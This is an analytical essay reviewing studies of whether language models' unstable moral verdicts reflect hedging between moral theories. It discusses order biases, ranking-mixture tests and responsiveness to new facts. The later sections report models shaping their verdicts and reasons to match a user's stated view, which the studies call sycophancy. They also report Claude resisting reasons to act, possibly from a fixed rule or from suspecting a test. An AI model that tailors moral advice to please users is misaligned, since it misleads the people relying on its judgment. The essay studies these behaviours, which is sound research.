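GPT-5.4-mini showed no detectable bias, despite many dilemmas near the tie where one could have appeared. Huang's count of those dilemmas is generous, since for this model it includes several with stances beyond 0.3. Huang still cautions that failing to detect a bias doesn't prove there is none, and the interval is consistent with a moderate one.

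Gemini 3 Flash gives firm verdicts on almost every dilemma, so its probabilities stay near 0 or 1 and a bias can barely change them. According to the fit, its average effect is small because two biases oppose each other, one against the word "yes" and one towards the first option. Opus 5 switches between verdicts so abruptly that very few dilemmas fall in the range where a bias could show, so the data aren't enough to determine how susceptible it is.

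Gemini's hidden bias is less of a problem for the close-call reply than it sounds, because it changes the likelier verdict only in close calls, where the model rates the two courses within about 0.06 of each other on a scale from −1 to +1. At an exact tie, the fitted word effect would make the model choose an option about 23% of the time when "yes" supports it and 77% of the time when "no" does.

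### How close is close?

With reasoning off, Claude Haiku 4.5 has a word effect of −0.42 (interval −0.62 to −0.29). According to the fit, the answer word changes the likelier verdict in every dilemma with a stance within 0.42 of neutral. Based on Haiku's ratings, seven of the 18 dilemmas fall within that range, or four to fifteen if we use the ends of the interval.

In one of the seven dilemmas, which is about killing a tyrant, Haiku rates the option that serves the greater good 0.36 higher on average than the one that follows the rule. But its fitted probability of endorsing the greater-good option is 89% when that means answering "no" and 46% when it means answering "yes". In six of the seven dilemmas, the gap between Haiku's ratings of the two options is larger than the typical variation in its ratings between equivalent questions, so these preferences are hard to dismiss as noise.

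A comparison of two models supports a similar conclusion. With reasoning off, Sonnet 4.5's and GPT-5.4-mini's stances on the 18 dilemmas are similarly distributed, with averages of 0.06 and 0.13 and standard deviations of 0.47 and 0.45. If close calls caused the instability, the two models should be about equally unstable, but Huang puts their susceptibility to the answer word at −0.70 and −0.03, respectively.

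Exact ties also can't explain most of the effect that stated preferences and emotional appeals have on the choice of whom to save, for the reason given in the last section.

Reasoning often makes the close-call reply more plausible. When Haiku reasons before answering, its word effect falls from 0.42 to 0.17, and the number of dilemmas within that distance of neutral falls from seven to four. Its s falls too, so the word has about as much influence as before at an exact tie, but over a narrower range. In Opus 5, the effect falls from 0.23 to 0.02. But in GPT-5.4-mini, it rises from almost zero to +0.21 at the low reasoning setting, so reasoning doesn't reliably confine the bias to close calls.

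### Could incommensurable values widen the zone?

So far we have assumed that a hedger knows its credences exactly. Suppose instead that the person with the secret can only place their credence in theory A between 0.55 and 0.65. At 0.55, revealing the secret is worth it if theory B values doing so above about −12.2. At 0.65, the threshold is about −18.6. If theory B's value falls between these thresholds, the person's credences don't settle whether to reveal the secret, so a reasonable hedger can be undecided across a range of cases rather than only at an exact tie.

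Incommensurable options could widen the zone further. Two options are incommensurable for an agent if it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) illustrates this with a choice between two bundles, one with 3 apples and 4 oranges and the other with 1 apple and 7 oranges. Whether the bundles are incommensurable depends on the agent's preferences, not on the fact that apples and oranges differ in kind. Choices between moral theories could also involve incommensurability, since it is contentious whether we can compare the theories' values on one scale. A person might then be unable to say whether sparing someone trouble outweighs breaking a promise, without thinking the two exactly balance.

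The small-improvement test distinguishes indifference from incommensurability. If we add one orange to the first bundle, someone who was indifferent should now prefer it, because it is better than a bundle they liked as much as the second. If they still have no preference, they weren't indifferent before, and the bundles are incommensurable.

The zone has limits. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) points out that people who think such gaps in preference can be rational typically accept that a large enough improvement will often settle the choice. Some philosophers deny that outcomes can be incomparable at all. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) argues that a slight improvement cannot leave two outcomes incomparable without violating other plausible principles about what makes an outcome better.

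To apply the test to a language model, a researcher would improve one option slightly and ask the question in both orders. In the case about the secret, for example, revealing it might also save the third person a small fee.

| Why the verdict followed the order | After a small improvement | After a large improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | Improved option wins in both orders | Improved option wins in both orders |
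| Incommensurable options | May still follow the order | Improved option usually wins in both orders |
| Constant position bias | Still follows the order | Improved option wins in both orders |

The test can therefore rule out exact ties, but it can't distinguish incommensurability from a position bias. For the invented model with m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, moving the stance from 0 to 0.05 changes the probabilities under the two orders from 82% and 18% to 85% and 22%. The order still largely determines the choice, as it could if the options were incommensurable.

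Haiku's wide margin could in principle be a zone of this kind. The ratings don't exclude it, because Haiku rates each course separately rather than comparing them. But incommensurability depends on what the agent prefers, and brief reasoning reduces Haiku's margin by more than half. The simpler explanation is that the word "no" had been overriding preferences Haiku already had, though reasoning may instead help it form new ones.

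### What models do when they can call a tie

A more direct approach is to let the model say that neither option is better. A person who was indifferent, or who found the options incommensurable, would have good reason to give that answer.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models and people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like age, drinking habits and number of dependents. In some versions, respondents could also choose to be undecided, for example by flipping a coin. Models rarely chose this, and people chose it more often. When they had to pick a patient, the models were also very consistent. Across 14 pairs, each repeated 60 times, between 0.2% and 6.2% of their answers went against the majority choice, compared with 17.3% for people.

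That last comparison is less informative than it looks because the human figure combines answers from many people who may each have had a firm opinion, while the model figures come from asking one model repeatedly. The models also saw their earlier answers in the same conversation. The finding about coin flips is stronger, although the models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are no longer current.

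*Consistency Is Not Validity* measures both explicit ties and order flips. Two judge models, with about 4 billion and 31 billion parameters, compared 15,000 pairs of arguments in both orders and could declare a tie. They judged the quality of arguments rather than giving moral verdicts, but the format is the same.

| Result | 4B judge | 31B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs without a consistent winner | 33.5% | 10.7% |
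| Explicit ties | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Flips where people saw little difference | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| Flips where people strongly preferred one argument | 22.7% | 2.6% |

Almost all of the indecision consisted of order flips. For the larger judge, flips were mostly limited to pairs that people also found close, as the close-call reply predicts. The smaller judge still flipped on more than a fifth of the pairs where people had a strong preference. When it answered consistently on those pairs, it agreed with people 93.3% of the time, so most of those pairs can't have been very hard. The paper attributes the remaining flips to the model's limited capacity.

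In the Reddit study, models could also ask for more information instead of assigning blame. They withheld a verdict in only 2.0% of replies when van Nuenen and Sachdeva put the instructions in the system message, and in 0.2% when the researchers asked for the explanation first.

A model that hedges could still rarely call a tie, because a maximizer of expected choiceworthiness should almost never face an exact one. But then exact ties can't explain why a model's verdicts often change with the order of the options. The reply works only if models are often undecided and almost never report it. This is possible, because their training may reward a definite answer even when either would do. Dickerson and colleagues found that further training on a small number of human decisions made models express indecision more often, so how often a model calls a tie partly reflects its training. Even then,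 the cases the models left undecided didn't match the ones people left undecided.

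## Do the choices look like draws from several moral rankings?

In the study that tests this idea most directly, most sets of choices don't look like draws from several moral rankings. Wasson and colleagues collected 60 sets from five models, and a mixture of consistent rankings fits only 13 of them. Mixtures do better in another study, which measures how well they predict a model's choices. But by the same method, some models also seem to have several rankings of American cities by population.

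A defender of the hedging reading could argue that a model has several coherent moral outlooks and answers from one at a time, so that its verdicts conflict even though each is principled. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, call this a "parliament of thoughts". They point out that models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many annotators who may also disagree. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the preferences a model displays depend on the persona it adopts. A model that picked an outlook at random for each answer, in proportion to its credence in each, would be hedging. Wasson and colleagues note that such a mixture may be desirable in a model whose users have different moral commitments.

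### What a mixture of rankings allows

Suppose a model compares three acts, two at a time, and says which of the two is morally worse. The acts are throwing a cat across the room, taking a shortcut to win a marathon, and joking with competitors about your own company's bad year. Each time it answers, it uses one of four rankings.

| Ranking, worst act first | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Cat, marathon, joke | 40% |
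| Marathon, joke, cat | 20% |
| Joke, cat, marathon | 20% |
| Joke, marathon, cat | 20% |

The model then calls throwing the cat worse than cheating in 60% of answers, and cheating worse than the joke in 60%, but throwing the cat worse than the joke in only 40%. The majority verdicts form a cycle, although every answer comes from a consistent ranking.

A mixture can't produce just any pattern, though. Suppose a model ranks x above y in 90% of its draws and y above z in 90%. At most 10% of the draws put y above x and at most 10% put z above y, so at least 80% follow the order x, y, z. The model must therefore choose x over z at least 80% of the time. In general, for any three options,

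P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The pattern in the cat example gives 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, so it passes. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give 1.3, so no mixture of rankings can produce them. Yet they fit a single ranking with some errors, because each choice follows the order x, y, z at least half the time. A set of choices can therefore pass either test and fail the other.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) write in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* that checking this inequality for every set of three options is enough when there are at most five options. Wasson and colleagues had seven, so they checked by computer whether any weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings would reproduce a model's choice probabilities.

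### Sixty sets of choices

Each of the seven options was a one-sentence story describing a violation of a different moral principle: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. The models compared two stories at a time and had to answer with the number of the worse one. Wasson and colleagues used six blocks of stories, from the most severe to the mildest, and showed all 21 pairs in each block in both orders, which gives 12 sets of choices per model.

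They tested each set in three ways. A weak single ranking fits if, in every choice, the model picks the option the ranking favors with a probability of at least 0.5. A decisive single ranking fits if that probability is always at least 0.9. The mixture test allows any number of rankings with any weights.

| Model, reasoning off | Weak single ranking fits | Decisive single ranking fits | Mixture fits |
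|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

The 36 passes are far more than chance would produce. If coin flips decided which story won each of the 21 comparisons, the results would form a consistent ranking only 0.24% of the time.

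The 13 passes on the mixture test are harder to interpret, because the test is very strict. A model that follows the ranking x, y, z with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95 fails it (0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 = 1.03, which is above the limit of 1), although its choices almost always fit that ranking. At least three of the eight decisive sets failed the test. One of them came from GPT-5.2, which gave the same decisive ranking of the fourth block in both orders but passed the mixture test in only one.

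If a model has the same chance of answering by coin flip on every pair, that noise can't cause a failure, because choosing 50–50 on every pair is itself a mixture, with equal weight on every ranking. Noise that varies from pair to pair can cause one. The paper reports only whether each set passed, not how far the failures were from a mixture or what tolerance the test allowed. More than 13 of the sets are probably close to a mixture.

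### Reversing the pairs

The effect of presentation order is a more serious problem for the several-rankings hypothesis. A model that draws a ranking at random should be equally likely to draw a given ranking whichever story comes first. But in 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the pairs changed the ranking or changed which stories did not fit it. Only two comparisons, both from GPT-5.2, gave the same complete ranking in both orders.

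Some of those 26 changes are tiny. In the most severe block, GPT-5.2 only swapped authority and sanctity, which were adjacent in its ranking. The close-call reply can easily explain that swap, but what Grok did with the same stories is harder to explain this way.

| Place | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | Liberty | Loyalty |
| 2 | Physical care | Emotional care |
| 3 | Fairness | Authority |
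| 4 | Sanctity | Sanctity |
| 5 | Emotional care | Fairness |
| 6 | Authority | Physical care |
| 7 | Loyalty | Liberty |

The liberty story is about a man who stops his wife from leaving home or seeing other people. In the loyalty story, an American ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are. Grok treated the husband's conduct as the worst of the seven in one order and the least bad in the other.

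Grok's rankings under the two story orders disagree on 20 of the 21 pairs. In those 20 cases, its likelier answer was the same number in both orders, even though that number stood for a different story each time. Yet its choices in the reversed order passed all three tests. A set of choices can therefore appear to follow a decisive moral ranking and still depend mostly on the positions of the stories.

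A mixture of moral rankings fits the choices in both option orders in only four of the 30 comparisons, two from GPT-5.2 and two from DeepSeek. Even in those four, the ranking implied by the majority of choices shifted somewhat between orders. A defender of the mixture explanation could suggest that option order affects which ranking the model draws, but then whoever writes the question controls the odds of drawing each ranking, as with the secret.

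### How averaging creates a ranking

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 sets of probabilities and ran the tests again. The averages for four of the five models now fit both a weak single ranking and a mixture, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's average passed the mixture test, although none of its 12 separate sets had. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact.

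The average of two mixtures of rankings is also a mixture, so if a model passes in both option orders, its average passes too. But the average can also pass when the model fails in both orders. Suppose that in one order a model always picks x over y and y over z, but splits evenly between x and z. Its probabilities are 1, 1 and 0.5, which break the inequality. In the other order it picks the same option numbers, so the probabilities are 0, 0 and 0.5, which no mixture can produce either. The average is 0.5 for every pair, which passes. An analyst who saw only the average could conclude that the model had a variety of moral outlooks, when it had mostly been choosing by option number.

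The paper's abstract overstates one part of this finding by saying that the averaged structure matched no individual set of choices. In the paper's tables, GPT-5.2's average ranking is identical to the one it gave for the fourth block in both orders.

Averaging over blocks also differs from averaging over orders, because the blocks contain different stories. GPT-5.2 ranked the sanctity violation worst in the third block, where a woman has sex with the body of a loved one, but last or second to last in the mildest block, where a man in a gay bar offers sex to anyone who buys him a drink. A person with one settled moral outlook could do the same. Human raters also judged the physical-care story more severe than the loyalty story in every block, so the first and last places in the average rankings may reflect how bad these particular stories are rather than how much the models value each principle.

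Several reassuring results come from pooled data. Song and colleagues tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on choices between money gambles. They combined the two presentation orders before testing for violations, and found substantial evidence of one only 11 times. Mazeika and colleagues also pooled the orders, and found that cycles become rarer as models get larger.

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025) reports the human experiment that Wasson and colleagues adapted. Every participant's choices were consistent with a mixture of rankings. But researchers can only estimate a person's choice probabilities from repeated trials, and Wasson and colleagues cite this experiment as an example of aggregation. It is therefore fairer to compare the participants with the models' averages, four out of five of which were also consistent with a mixture of rankings.

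### Some hedgers go in circles

Wasson and colleagues argue that if no ranking can represent a model's choices, we have no grounds for saying that it weighs moral values. This is too strong if the model could be combining several theories. Suppose the four rankings in the cat example belong to four moral theories, and a hedger's credences in them are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. If the hedger settles each pair by a vote weighted by credence, it judges throwing the cat worse than cheating, cheating worse than the joke, and the joke worse than throwing the cat, each by 60 to 40.

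Chawla and colleagues trace the problem to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections, and Condorcet later formalized it as the voting paradox. It arises only when there are at least three theories and none has more than half the credence, since otherwise one theory wins every vote. The Borda method and a moral parliament both amount to a credence-weighted vote when given two options at a time.

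| Hedging rule | Can its verdicts form a cycle? | Do its choices fit a mixture? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | No | Yes |
| Borda method or moral parliament, one pair at a time | Yes | Not if they form a cycle |
| Draw by credence | Yes, if we take the majority of its answers | Yes |

The top row assumes that each theory gives an act the same value whatever the alternative is. The choice in each pair is then the act with the higher total, so the choices can't form a cycle.

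Intransitive choices therefore don't rule out hedging, but none of these rules allows the order of a pair to matter. A few of the cycles persist when the order is reversed. In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had a cycle among the same three stories in both orders: someone interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a retired general says he would never buy American products. A vote among theories could produce these cycles, but so could many other processes. The models also had to answer immediately, so the study doesn't show whether the cycles would persist if the models reasoned first.

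### Several rankings of city populations

Chawla and colleagues provide the best evidence for the several-rankings hypothesis. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair from a set of 50 items, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt. In one task, adapted from the Moral Machine, the models chose which of two people a runaway car should kill. GPT-OSS 20B chose to kill a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred killing the old woman to killing the athlete.

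The researchers first showed that a single ranking with independent noise can't explain such inconsistencies, and this held when they fixed the prompt and the order. (They call these single-ranking models "random utility models", whereas Wasson and colleagues use a similar name for mixtures.) They then fitted a model that allows up to five rankings plus some random choice, and tested it on held-out pairs. It usually predicted these at least as well as a single ranking did, with some of the largest gains on the moral dilemmas.

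Predicting well is easier than passing Wasson and colleagues' test, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But the same method also finds several rankings in cases where moral outlooks can't be the reason. The table shows the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally.

| Model | Whom to sacrifice | Which city is larger |
|---|---|---|
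| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion about facts, but interpret the multiple rankings in the moral task as pluralism about values. They may be right, but the fitted numbers look much the same in both cases, and they acknowledge that the rankings have not been independently validated.

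The human data are easier to interpret. The main ranking, with 59% of the weight, favors saving children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favors saving doctors and executives. The two rankings fitted to Gemma 3 12B resemble neither. One of them favors saving pregnant women but sacrificing small children, which is hard to match to any familiar moral theory.

The order of the options could also account for some of the extra rankings, because the fitted model has no term for it. If a language model ranked people one way in the original order and another way in the reversed order, the fit could treat these as two outlooks. Gemma 4 31B fails the single-ranking test on the moral dilemmas, but the fit gives it only one ranking, so its inconsistencies must come from something other than multiple rankings.

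### Holding the theory fixed

Another approach is to tell the model which moral theory to use. If it applies only that theory, it isn't hedging between theories, so any remaining instability must have another cause, such as uncertainty about the facts or about what the theory implies.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tried something close to this. They wrote four scenarios and paired each with nine questions, three each in the style of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They then translated three models' answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions between answers within the same school. They report contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons.

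That maximum is seven of the nine comparisons for deontology in the scenario where you tell your mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband is at the grocery store. Across all the scenarios, there were contradictions in nine of 36 comparisons for deontology, seven for utilitarianism and three for virtue ethics. The models were also small: GPT-OSS 20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

The prompts don't really hold the theory fixed, because they suggest a school of thought without naming it or instructing the model to follow it. The question also changes. One deontological prompt describes lying to your mother as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, while another describes telling her the truth as putting a rule above your duty to protect her. Both include the question of whether the act described is morally correct, but a deontologist who accepts both duties could reasonably discuss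 the two prompts differently.

Some of the contradictions are also very slight. Llama's answer to one questioner was that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and its answer to another was that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. The researchers counted these as inconsistent because one formula describes a state of affairs and the other an obligation, although both answers avoid a firm verdict in much the same way. The study therefore adds little evidence against hedging. A better version would instruct the model to judge only by a single standard, such as overall well-being, and then change only the order of the options.

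### Can the reasons identify the ranking?

If a model answers from one moral outlook at a time, its explanation might show which one it used. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 trolley problems about a self-driving car and had another model sort the models' reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist and eight deontological. Their score is the consequentialist share of the reasons minus the deontological share, so it runs from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist).

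Reasoning before the verdict was almost evenly balanced between deontology and consequentialism, with an average score of +0.05, while explanations after it leaned consequentialist, averaging +0.23. The paper describes the earlier reasoning as leaning deontological, but it clearly did so only in dilemmas about gender (−0.14).

The verdicts also changed. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. As with the Reddit dilemmas, this change alone is weak evidence against hedging. But when models decided first, they saved fewer people and yet gave more consequentialist reasons for their choices.

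This is partly because of how the reasons were labelled. Samway and colleagues label saving the vulnerable as deontological and saving the strong as consequentialist, and many philosophers would dispute both labels. They also label treating all lives as equal as deontological, yet models that gave this reason more often also tended to save the larger group. Still, reasons given before the verdict predicted the models' choices better than reasons given afterwards, so an explanation given after a verdict is a poor guide to which moral outlook, if any, produced the verdict.

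## Do verdicts respond to the features that moral theories count?

Recent models change their verdicts when morally relevant facts change, so their verdicts don't depend only on layout. In the largest experiment on this, the change is several times bigger than the effect of argument order. But the new facts in that experiment would matter under almost any moral theory, so responding to them doesn't show that a model gives weight to several theories at once.

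A steady verdict isn't enough to show hedging either, since a model that always refrains has one too. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) defines moral competence as reaching acceptable verdicts for appropriate moral reasons, so a model that reaches them in some other way performs well without being competent. The paper cites several earlier works for this idea, including a roadmap for evaluating moral competence (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). To say that a model hedges is also to make a claim about its reasons, so testing for hedging requires responsiveness tests as well as invariance tests.

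### The same answer to a different case

One older model gave nearly the same answer whatever the case said. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 one-sentence descriptions of behavior from earlier studies and changed a few words in each, sometimes only one letter, to give it a very different meaning. They had 374 people in the US rate either the original or the new sentences from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and collected ten ratings of each sentence from each of four models.

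| Original | New version | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.9, then +0.5 | −3.9, then −3.8 |
| Campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.6, then −1.4 | +3.9, then +3.8 |
| Finds an expensive briefcase and looks for its owner | Looks for its key | +3.4, then −0.5 | +3.6, then +3.7 |
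| Sets traps to kill stray cats | To kill rats | −2.8, then +1.2 | −4.0, then −1.6 |

Across the 30 items, the edits moved people's average ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The model's ratings of the two versions correlate at 0.99, which would show high consistency if the edits were trivial. Hedging can't explain why its ratings changed so little, since no serious moral theory condemns giving an old man a shave.

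Some of the new sentences are absurd. In one, a man stops his wife from leaving Earth or meeting aliens, and a model might mistake that for an error and rate the familiar sentence instead, although the instructions warned that surprising words were not errors. The models are also old, and even these differed in how far their ratings moved. Llama 3.1 70B's ratings moved by 1.18 points, and those of Centaur, a version of it trained on people's answers in psychology experiments, moved by 1.25.

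The result still matters for tests of option order and labels, because many of them, including Huang's, reuse published dilemmas. If a model recognizes a dilemma and recalls the usual answer, its verdict will look stable across formats, but the test won't show whether the verdict would have changed with the facts.

### New facts and small talk

Tennant and colleagues tested four newer models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro) on 200 dilemmas in which two values conflict. Half the dilemmas came from everyday life, and half were about risky choices that an AI agent might face. Each came with one reason for an action and one reason against it. In one dilemma, someone with a small budget is buying supplies for a charity event and notices that the cheap goods at a dollar store come from sweatshops.

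A scripted user described the dilemma, gave both reasons, and ended by asking, "So what do I do?" The researchers varied which reason came first, whether the reasons came in one message or two, and whether the user leaned towards acting, leaned against it, or gave no view. They also varied whether the user added nothing just before the final question, a new relevant fact, or a cheerful remark on another topic, with the fact or remark written either normally or in capital letters. This gave 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 60 conversations per dilemma, or 48,000 in total across the four models.

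The models could answer in any form, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored each recommendation on a nine-step scale from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it), with 0 for "it depends". Its scores exactly matched those of two human raters 86% of the time, and the raters matched each other 94% of the time.

In the everyday dilemmas, adding a relevant fact moved the final recommendation in the direction the fact supported, by an average of as much as 0.66. On this scale, that is roughly the distance from "it depends" to recommending most of the action. Claude's recommendations moved the least, by up to 0.4. The cheerful remarks moved no model's average by more than 0.03, and capital letters made no difference.

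The researchers decided in advance to treat any effect of irrelevant remarks below 0.20 as negligible. That limit is generous, because users' stated views moved recommendations by less than 0.20 and the researchers counted those shifts as a failure. But the measured effects of the remarks are so small that a much stricter limit would lead to the same conclusion.

A more serious problem is that the weather is a weak distractor. When the user asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether it had noticed how gorgeous the weather was, the model joked about the change of subject, chatted briefly, and returned to the dilemma when the user did. The unpleasant stories that Shaw and colleagues placed directly before a scenario were more distracting, at least for small models.

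### What the new facts were

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the new facts, with instructions to change the other model's mind by introducing a time limit or a physical constraint. In one dilemma, a wildlife researcher alone in a forest at night hears strange noises and wonders whether to investigate. In the new message, the noise sounds like a person whispering for help, a fallen tree blocks the way back, and about 60 seconds are left. In another dilemma, a hotel guest wants to expose a resort that exploits local people, and then learns that armed guards search everyone's devices before they can leave.

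A consequentialist, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would all take a cry for help or an armed guard into account. A model that followed any one of these theories would therefore change its advice, as would a model that hedged between them. Many of the constraints also change what the user can do, and a model can work out that someone has no time to act even if it doesn't weigh any moral theories.

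The messages argue for a conclusion as well as stating facts. All five printed examples end with a leading question, such as "shouldn't I investigate the source immediately?" Part of the change in the models' verdicts could therefore be deference to what the user plainly wants. Deference probably isn't the main cause, because verdicts changed much less when users simply stated a view. But those users stated their view early in the conversation and without an argument, so the comparison isn't exact. A cleaner test would state only the new fact.

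Tennant and colleagues did one check with more obviously moral content. Testing only Claude, they replaced the constraint with a new person affected by the choice, such as a waiting grandmother, and got similar results. But the main moral theories agree that a grandmother matters, so this check can't show hedging either.

### Why the last reason counts more

When the user gave both reasons in one message, their order did not significantly change any model's average recommendation. When the reasons came in separate messages, the second had more influence on all four models. The table compares this recency effect with the effect of the user's view. The numbers are shifts in log-odds towards recommending the action, and a shift of 0.5 multiplies the odds of a higher score by about 1.65.

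| Model | User leans towards acting, not against | Reason for acting comes last, two messages | Reason for acting comes last, one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

The right-hand column favors the hedging reading. Its results fit that reading much better than most of the option-order results above, perhaps because these models could reason before answering and had no answer words or labels to choose between. But an average can be near zero because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

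Reversing the order of the two reasons flipped the recommendation between acting and not acting in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons over two messages instead of one flipped it in 10% to 24% of cases. There is no baseline for how often the recommendation flips when the same prompt is rerun. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and used one random seed per model because of the cost, and they acknowledge that commercial models can still vary at that setting. Some of the flips would probably have happened on a rerun, but random variation wouldn't consistently favor the later reason.

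The recency effect could be a response to evidence, since a point that a user brings up late in a conversation may be the one they care about most. Tennant and colleagues note that the order of the considerations could hint at the user's view. This may partly explain the effect in GPT and the two Geminis. It explains the effect in Claude poorly, because Claude hardly reacted when the user stated a view outright but still gave extra weight to the later reason. And even if the models inferred the user's view correctly, what the user hopes to hear isn't a moral reason for or against buying the goods.

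When the two reasons come in separate messages, the model also replies to the first before it sees the second, so reversing the order changes its own earlier reply. A hedger has no reason to give that reply any weight, since in either order it has seen both reasons by the final question.

A new fact shifted GPT-5.4 Pro's log-odds by 2.9 to 3.4, six or seven times the recency effect of 0.50. For Claude, the ratio is about four. These ratios are probably too high, because they come from separate statistical fits, and the fit for recency combines conversations in which the new facts pointed in opposite directions. That adds variation the fit doesn't account for, which tends to shrink the estimated recency effect.

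The effect of users' views is small on average, at 0.04 to 0.13 points on the scale for the three models that showed it, but it reached 1.5 points in some dilemmas. The researchers argue that these models adapt both their verdicts and their reasons to the user, and call this moral deliberative sycophancy. A judge model found more rationalizing language after users stated a view. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro told a reluctant artist to think of an ordinary job as a "patron". But the judge also found such language when users had stated no view, so the evidence about reasons is weaker than the evidence about verdicts.

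### When Claude doesn't move

In the dilemmas about AI agents, new reasons for acting shifted Claude's verdicts by only 0.15 on average, though Claude still responded to new reasons against acting. The other three models usually reversed their verdicts.

A hedger could also behave this way, even though the behavior looks like a failure to respond to moral reasons. If an action is very bad according to one theory, making it slightly better according to another shouldn't change the hedger's choice. In the example of the solemn promise, doubling the benefit of revealing the secret would only produce a tie. An AI agent that could do serious damage by acting might have good reason to be harder to persuade to act than to refrain.

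Claude could also be following a fixed rule against risky actions, or it may have distrusted the user. In the resort dilemma, from the everyday set, it wrote that "each round of this conversation has escalated constraints to justify inaction." Tennant and colleagues suggest that it may have recognized the conversation as a test. Gemini both wrote the new facts and scored the replies, so some of the difference between Claude and the Gemini models could be due to Gemini finding its own style of argument persuasive.

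One way to separate these explanations is to keep increasing the benefit of acting. A hedger should change its verdict once the benefit is large enough, and should require a larger benefit when the possible damage is greater, while a model following a fixed rule would never change its verdict. The study used only one new fact per conversation, so it can't show whether Claude would change its verdict as the benefit grew.

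### Noticing what matters

A model can give weight to a feature of a case only if it detects that feature. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard test cases make morally relevant features too easy to detect, because they leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" and "lie" that point to the moral issue.

In the first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people answered questions about 12 published cases, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. Four of the models did better than the human group at picking out the morally important features, and none did worse. The second experiment used 12 new cases, with the loaded words removed and the relevant features mixed in with irrelevant detail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 now did worse than the human group.

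The gap is modest. Even for Claude, the weakest of the three models, the estimate implies that judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time. The comparison also favors the humans, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers for each case but took each model's first answer. The judges rated professional philosophers no higher than ordinary people, so the ratings may not measure moral skill well.

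Some of the same researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion a year later, in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. This paper, mentioned earlier, tests whether eight models list the same moral features when a prompt contains distractions. It uses 1,000 short cases, called MORPH-1K, and some of the distractions are Shaw and colleagues' stories. The researchers converted each list to a numerical representation of its meaning and calculated how similar pairs of lists were, with 1 as the maximum score. Lists from the same case with and without distractions had average scores of 0.80 to 0.86. Lists from unrelated cases averaged 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model.

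So the clutter didn't make models list something entirely different. It is harder to tell whether it had a smaller effect, because that requires comparison with the score for two lists from the same clean case, which wouldn't be exactly 1. The measure may also miss reversals. Schröder and colleagues point out that most language models have treated opposites such as "good" and "bad" as very similar, so a list that included the patient's consent might score close to one that included the lack of it. The measure can detect large failures, since a tiny model scored near the level for unrelated cases under some conditions.

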